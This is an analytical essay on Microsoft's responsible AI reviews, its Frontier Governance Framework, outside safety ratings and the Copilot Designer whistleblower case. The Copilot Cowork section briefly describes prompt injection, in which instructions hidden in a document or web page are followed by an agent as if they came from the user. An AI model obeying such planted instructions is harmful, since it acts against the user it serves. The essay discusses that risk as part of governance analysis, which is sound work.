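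By the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. Microsoft presents this as a success. It probably shows that the tool saves time, but it is weaker evidence that the drafts are accurate, because a radiologist who trusts the software too much would also accept them unchanged. Over-reliance is one of the risks that reviews of health products often focus on.

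#### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out tasks in a user's Microsoft 365 account, such as sending email and scheduling meetings. Microsoft reviewed it because of its agentic capabilities, but doesn't say which of the three triggers it met. Sending an email rarely threatens human rights or risks physical injury, so the Office may be interpreting the triggers broadly for agents.

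The reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team identified several risks, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. The product team ran its own tests and reported "a higher degree of resistance" across the risk areas. Microsoft gives no scores and doesn't say what it compared Cowork with, so the result is hard to interpret.

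Cowork can only access data that its user can already open, and it won't evaluate individual employees' performance. It asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the initial instructions. That exception is practical because few people want to approve every step of a task they have just described, but it leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake.

Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June. The review therefore ended with conditions and a staged release, as it had for Smart Impression.

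### The end of emotion inference in Azure Face

When it published version two in June 2022, Microsoft also announced that Azure Face, its face analysis service, would no longer infer people's emotional states, or attributes such as gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and makeup.

The decision follows from the Standard's goal on fitness for purpose. That goal requires a team to document how well a model's output represents the concept it is supposed to represent. A model may detect a frown reliably, but a frown is not the same as anger. If evidence refutes an intended use, the team has to stop promoting that use and tell current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

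Crampton wrote that experts inside and outside Microsoft had pointed to the lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are. They had also raised privacy concerns and questioned whether inferences about emotion hold across regions and demographic groups. She didn't name the outside experts, but on her account their criticism came before the decision and contributed to it. She gave no separate explanation for dropping the other attributes. The case for dropping emotion is stronger, because there is no similar dispute over how to define an attribute like facial hair.

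Microsoft ruled out "open-ended API access" to emotion inference, meaning customers could no longer build it into any software they liked. Crampton named no exceptions, though her wording leaves room for some. For other systems that claim to read emotions, from faces or anything else, she promised careful analysis rather than a ban.

### How many cases Microsoft reviews

Microsoft's published totals show how the caseload grew. The 2021 post reported over 200 reviews since July 2019, and the 2024 report gave over 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. The 2025 report gives no total for 2024, but it says generative AI made up 77% of that year's cases, up from nearly 70% in 2023. By June 2026 the total had passed 1,900. If the 2024 report's count ended in December 2023, subtracting each total from the next gives the approximate caseload for the periods without published figures.

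| Period | Cases | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to January 2021 | Over 200 | 11 |
| January 2021 to December 2022 | About 400 (by subtraction) | 17 |
| 2023 | 300 | 25 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | About 550 (by subtraction) | 31 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 450 | 38 |

These numbers are approximate because Microsoft rounds its totals and sometimes counts submissions rather than finished reviews. Still, the monthly rate more than tripled, and it seems to have risen steadily rather than jumping when generative AI arrived.

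The nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in the year to June 2026 were part of a separate process, which teams go through before they release a generative AI product or feature, whether or not it meets a sensitive uses trigger. That process handled more than 1,300 cases in 2024. Sensitive uses review covers AI of any kind, but only if a project meets a trigger. A chatbot for patients could go through both, so adding the two totals would probably count some products twice.

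A growing caseload doesn't show that the reviews are strict. Microsoft was building far more AI in 2026 than in 2019, so the number of cases would have risen even if nothing else had changed. The wave of Covid-19 projects after March 2020 also added cases. Employees may have become better at recognizing sensitive uses, which would be an improvement, but the Office could still have approved every project they sent.

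The number of projects that Microsoft refused or changed would be more informative, but the company does not appear to have published it. Crampton wrote in 2021 that the process had led Microsoft to decline "opportunities", but she described only one. The annual reports describe the review and give examples of products that passed with conditions, but they include no count of refusals or changes.

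Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because a strict process could produce very few refusals, just as a lenient one would. Teams that learn what the Office will reject may drop their riskiest ideas before submitting them. To tell a strict process from a lenient one, an outsider would need to know what teams proposed and what the Office made them change, at least for a sample of cases.

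## What outside observers found

In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised, along with Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, to help develop AI safety standards that third parties could evaluate independently. Outsiders have since graded Microsoft several times, with scores from 3% to 75%. Much of that difference comes from what they measured. Some compared a policy paper with a government checklist, while others looked for preparations against the worst harms advanced AI might cause.

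### The 2023 safety policies

Crampton's October 2023 post summarized a longer paper in which Microsoft set out its safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The government released its own guidance on safety processes the same day, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Anyone could compare the policies with the guidance, but the exercise did not include inspecting what the companies did.

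Microsoft itself ran most of the checks it described. That fall, for example, its AI Red Team tested Bing Image Creator, building on OpenAI's tests of its new image model, DALL-E 3.

In the longer paper, Microsoft (2023) also described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran with OpenAI. The two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release. The board gave each company a second opinion, but it was hardly an outside opinion because both companies stood to gain from the release.

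### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) grew out of safety commitments that the company and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024. Under the framework, Microsoft tests whether its most advanced models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help someone carry out destructive cyberattacks, or complete expert-level work, including AI research, on their own.

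Microsoft first looks for early signs of these capabilities by running general benchmarks on subjects such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If a model performs at the frontier, testers assess it more deeply and try to draw out the most it can do, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. They then rate it low, medium, high or critical for each danger. Microsoft can't release a model rated high or critical until safeguards lower the rating to medium or below. It promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough.

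The thresholds are in words rather than numbers. A model that gives "some assistance" to an expert making a known weapon is a medium risk. One that gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with only a general science education is a high risk. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while the science of testing is young. That is reasonable, but two careful testers could disagree about what counts as "meaningful", and that judgment determines whether a model needs more safeguards.

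Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) allows qualified third parties to test a model or review the company's own tests. Microsoft's internal experts, who are independent of the team that built the model, decide whether to bring them in. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release. Crampton reviews any changes to the framework's practices before Microsoft adopts them.

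Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification and relevant evaluations, while protecting commercially sensitive information and details that could help an attacker. It will also disclose how third parties took part, "where applicable".

The 2026 version is stricter in some ways and looser in others. Microsoft added two dangers, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation, but set no thresholds for either, so a model can't yet fail on them. It also added a round of benchmarks after post-training, the stage when developers refine a model's behavior.

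In 2025, Microsoft promised to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. It now does so only if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially. The company also reviews the framework once a year instead of twice. The 2025 version covered any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to pre-train, along with others that Microsoft expected to have frontier capabilities. The new version takes its scope mainly from laws in the EU, California and New York.

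Microsoft lists these changes in a log, but describes them as "adjusting" a schedule or "aligning" the scope. A reader has to compare the two versions to learn that the deeper assessments became less frequent.

The framework also has a gap, which matters because Microsoft builds so many products on other developers' models. It covers models that Microsoft develops or substantially fine-tunes. Fine-tuning generally counts as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. A product that uses another company's model with lighter changes therefore seems to fall outside the framework, though it must still meet the Responsible AI Standard.

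### Certification and government testing

Auditors have also certified some of Microsoft's work against ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. In September 2026, Microsoft said that its certification covered products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot, and that few companies had certified such a broad portfolio.

This is a favorable outside judgment on the program, because the standard covers the kind of processes Crampton describes. It is not a judgment on how safely a particular product behaves. Crampton doesn't name the certifier or report what the auditors found in her post, though Microsoft keeps an online catalogue of its certifications.

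Government testing could reveal more about the models themselves. On 5 May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. The agreements let the government test models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may provide versions with some or all safeguards removed, which helps testers see what a model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

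Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that US officials were increasingly alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, and this alarm partly explains the timing of the agreements. The agreements also fulfilled a pledge the Trump administration made in July 2025.

It is less clear what the UK's AI Security Institute will test. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes pre-deployment testing by both institutes. In her post about the agreements, Crampton mentioned joint work to test Microsoft's frontier models but described the UK institute's part mostly as research into methods.

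In the same post, Microsoft promised to "share what we learn", but that does not commit it to publishing test results. Crampton didn't say what would happen if a model did badly, or whether either government could delay a release. The tests focus on national security and large-scale threats to public safety, so they will provide little evidence about whether, for example, software that ranks job applicants treats older people fairly.

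### How reviewers graded the 2023 policies

The most favorable score came from an academic study, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. Fifteen researchers compared six companies' summit papers with the 42 practices in the government's guidance. They gave a paper two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met, and none for the rest. At least two people checked every score.

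Microsoft scored 75%, tied for second with Google DeepMind. Anthropic led with 82%, OpenAI had 74%, and Amazon and Meta were well behind. The reviewers called Microsoft's security controls "excellent", but wanted a stronger commitment to protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Among other things, they suggested requiring several people to authorize access.

Microsoft lost most of its points on responsible capability scaling, meaning plans for managing risk as models become more powerful. The reviewers said that Microsoft only referred to a policy OpenAI was still writing. They overlooked the joint board's thresholds, but they were right that Microsoft had no published plan of its own. It published one, the framework, in February 2025.

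The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an indefinite pause on progress toward artificial general intelligence, judged the same papers much more harshly. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares wrote that none of the policies was close to adequate and that he would give every company an F. He and Matthew Gray both ranked Microsoft fourth of six, behind DeepMind and ahead of Amazon.

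Soares at first ranked Microsoft above DeepMind. He changed his mind after Gray pointed out that DeepMind had discussed the possibility of its AI helping someone assemble a bioweapon, while Microsoft never mentioned biological risks, nuclear risks or catastrophes. Gray concluded that Microsoft mostly wanted to keep its servers secure and comply with the law.

Microsoft has since addressed the omission on paper by including biological and nuclear weapons among the dangers in its framework. Soares's more lasting objection was that companies' written answers matter less than what they do. He proposed that independent actuaries assess each developer's risks, so the public wouldn't have to take the company's word for them.

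### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to measure companies' conduct but relied on what the companies disclosed. They broke the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. They left out journalism and leaks, so a company could lose points for good work it kept private but not for a failure that only reporters had uncovered.

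Microsoft scored 73.3%, or 22 of the 30 indicators. It came fourth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and well above the average of just over 50%. It received full marks for labeling AI-generated content. It also tied for the highest score on the commitment to secure model weights, on which 11 companies scored zero. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Microsoft helped found in 2023.

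One of the points Microsoft missed was for empowering trust and safety teams. To earn it, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their process before launching a model and had authorized their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

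By then Crampton had been writing about Microsoft's responsible AI teams for almost four years. Her posts make it hard to tell who can stop a product. The result is consistent with that, though it doesn't prove that the teams lacked authority. Of the study's indicators, this one is the most directly relevant to her program.

Microsoft also missed the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) direct access to their models. Microsoft's May 2026 agreement would probably earn it the point today.

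The scoring involved a fair amount of judgment. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole group settled the rest. The researchers partly blamed the commitments, which are so vague that it is hard to tell what would count as keeping them.

### Ratings of frontier safety

Microsoft does worse when assessed only on the most dangerous capabilities. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. They drew the criteria largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Microsoft scored 18%, tied with Amazon for sixth place and equal to the median.

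Even the highest-scoring company, Anthropic, got only 34%. A framework that combined every company's best practices would have reached 51%. Microsoft came third on risk treatment, which covers safeguards and security, with 28%, and fourth on governance, with 24%. Its score for identifying risks was 7%, tied for the lowest.

The researchers published in December 2025, so they graded the first version of Microsoft's framework. In the second, Microsoft says it looks for new risks through open-ended red-teaming and models how particular people might misuse a system. The researchers' criteria include both, so Microsoft's score for identifying risks would probably rise. However, the researchers also criticized companies for weakening commitments without a clear justification, and the less frequent assessments could be an example.

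The observers graded only the documents, checking whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company with a thorough framework would score well even if it ignored the framework, and careful testing would not raise the score of a company whose framework was thin.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reviewed how companies had followed up on the same 2024 commitments and reached a similar view. It found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including Microsoft, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The wording of Microsoft's thresholds for weapons supports that criticism.

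Microsoft received its lowest score from AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that rates what developers do to prevent extreme risks. In July 2025 it scored 3%, tied with xAI for fifth among seven developers, while Anthropic led with 27%. Microsoft got 1% for risk assessment and nothing for preventing misuse, sharing information about risks or preparing for extreme security threats. About three quarters of Microsoft's score came from support for safety research.

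The academic reviewers praised the controls that Microsoft described in 2023. AI Lab Watch gave Microsoft a zero for security, but it was rating preparation for extreme threats, and no company scored above 5% on that. Microsoft's low total is evidence that it was doing little about extreme risks from advanced models. It provides almost no evidence about the impact assessments and case reviews that make up most of Crampton's program.

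| Assessment | What it graded | Microsoft's score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2023 | A policy document, against UK government guidance | 75% | Joint 2nd of 6 |
| MIRI, 2023 | The same document, with a focus on catastrophic risk | No score | 4th of 6 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Conduct, as companies disclosed it | 73.3% | 4th of 16 |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Conduct related to extreme risks | 3% | Joint 5th of 7 |
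| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | A safety framework | 18% | Joint 6th of 12 |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a prominent scorecard, does not cover Microsoft. In July 2026 it graded nine developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, on subjects that included governance and accountability. Microsoft's own MAI models may eventually lead to its inclusion, but for now readers can't use the index to compare Microsoft's governance with that of the nine developers.

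### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

None of these ratings covers what happened when someone inside Microsoft thought a product was unsafe. Windows Central reported that Shane Jones, a principal software engineering manager, warned the company in December 2023 that its image generator, Copilot Designer (formerly Bing Image Creator), was producing violent and sexual pictures. Crampton had written about the AI Red Team's tests of the tool less than two months earlier.

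Jones raised the matter publicly in January 2024, saying that weaknesses in DALL-E 3 made such images easy to create. He also alleged that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked his attempts to alert the public, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and to Microsoft's board. He had met with US Senate staff the month before, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024).

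His main worry was that the tool added harmful content nobody had asked for. In the letter quoted in ABC17 News' *Microsoft employee*, he wrote that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualized image of a woman. He also objected that Microsoft was marketing the tool as safe, including for children, despite risks it knew about. This is a complaint about transparency as Microsoft defines it, since parents could easily misjudge such a product.

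Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer, or at least to change its age rating to show that it was for mature audiences. He also asked the board for an independent investigation, according to ABC17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. In his letter to the FTC, he said that Microsoft had refused to withdraw the tool.

The claim about the images is solid, because CNBC generated similar ones itself. The allegation about the lawyers rests on Jones's word. The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter but declined to comment further, so its response isn't evidence for either side.

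Jones criticized the program as well as the product. His letters were about Microsoft's "approach to responsible AI", according to Capital Brief's *Microsoft engineer warns its AI image tool creates violent, sexual images*. The AI Red Team may have missed the problem, which would be a failure of testing. It may instead have reported the problem and seen the product stay on the market anyway, which would mean that the testers had too little power.

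It is also unknown whether Copilot Designer went through sensitive uses review. A tool that shows violent or sexual pictures to children who asked for something harmless could arguably meet that review's trigger for psychological injury. If the Office of Responsible AI did review Copilot Designer, it can't have required the mature age rating that Jones was still asking for in March 2024.
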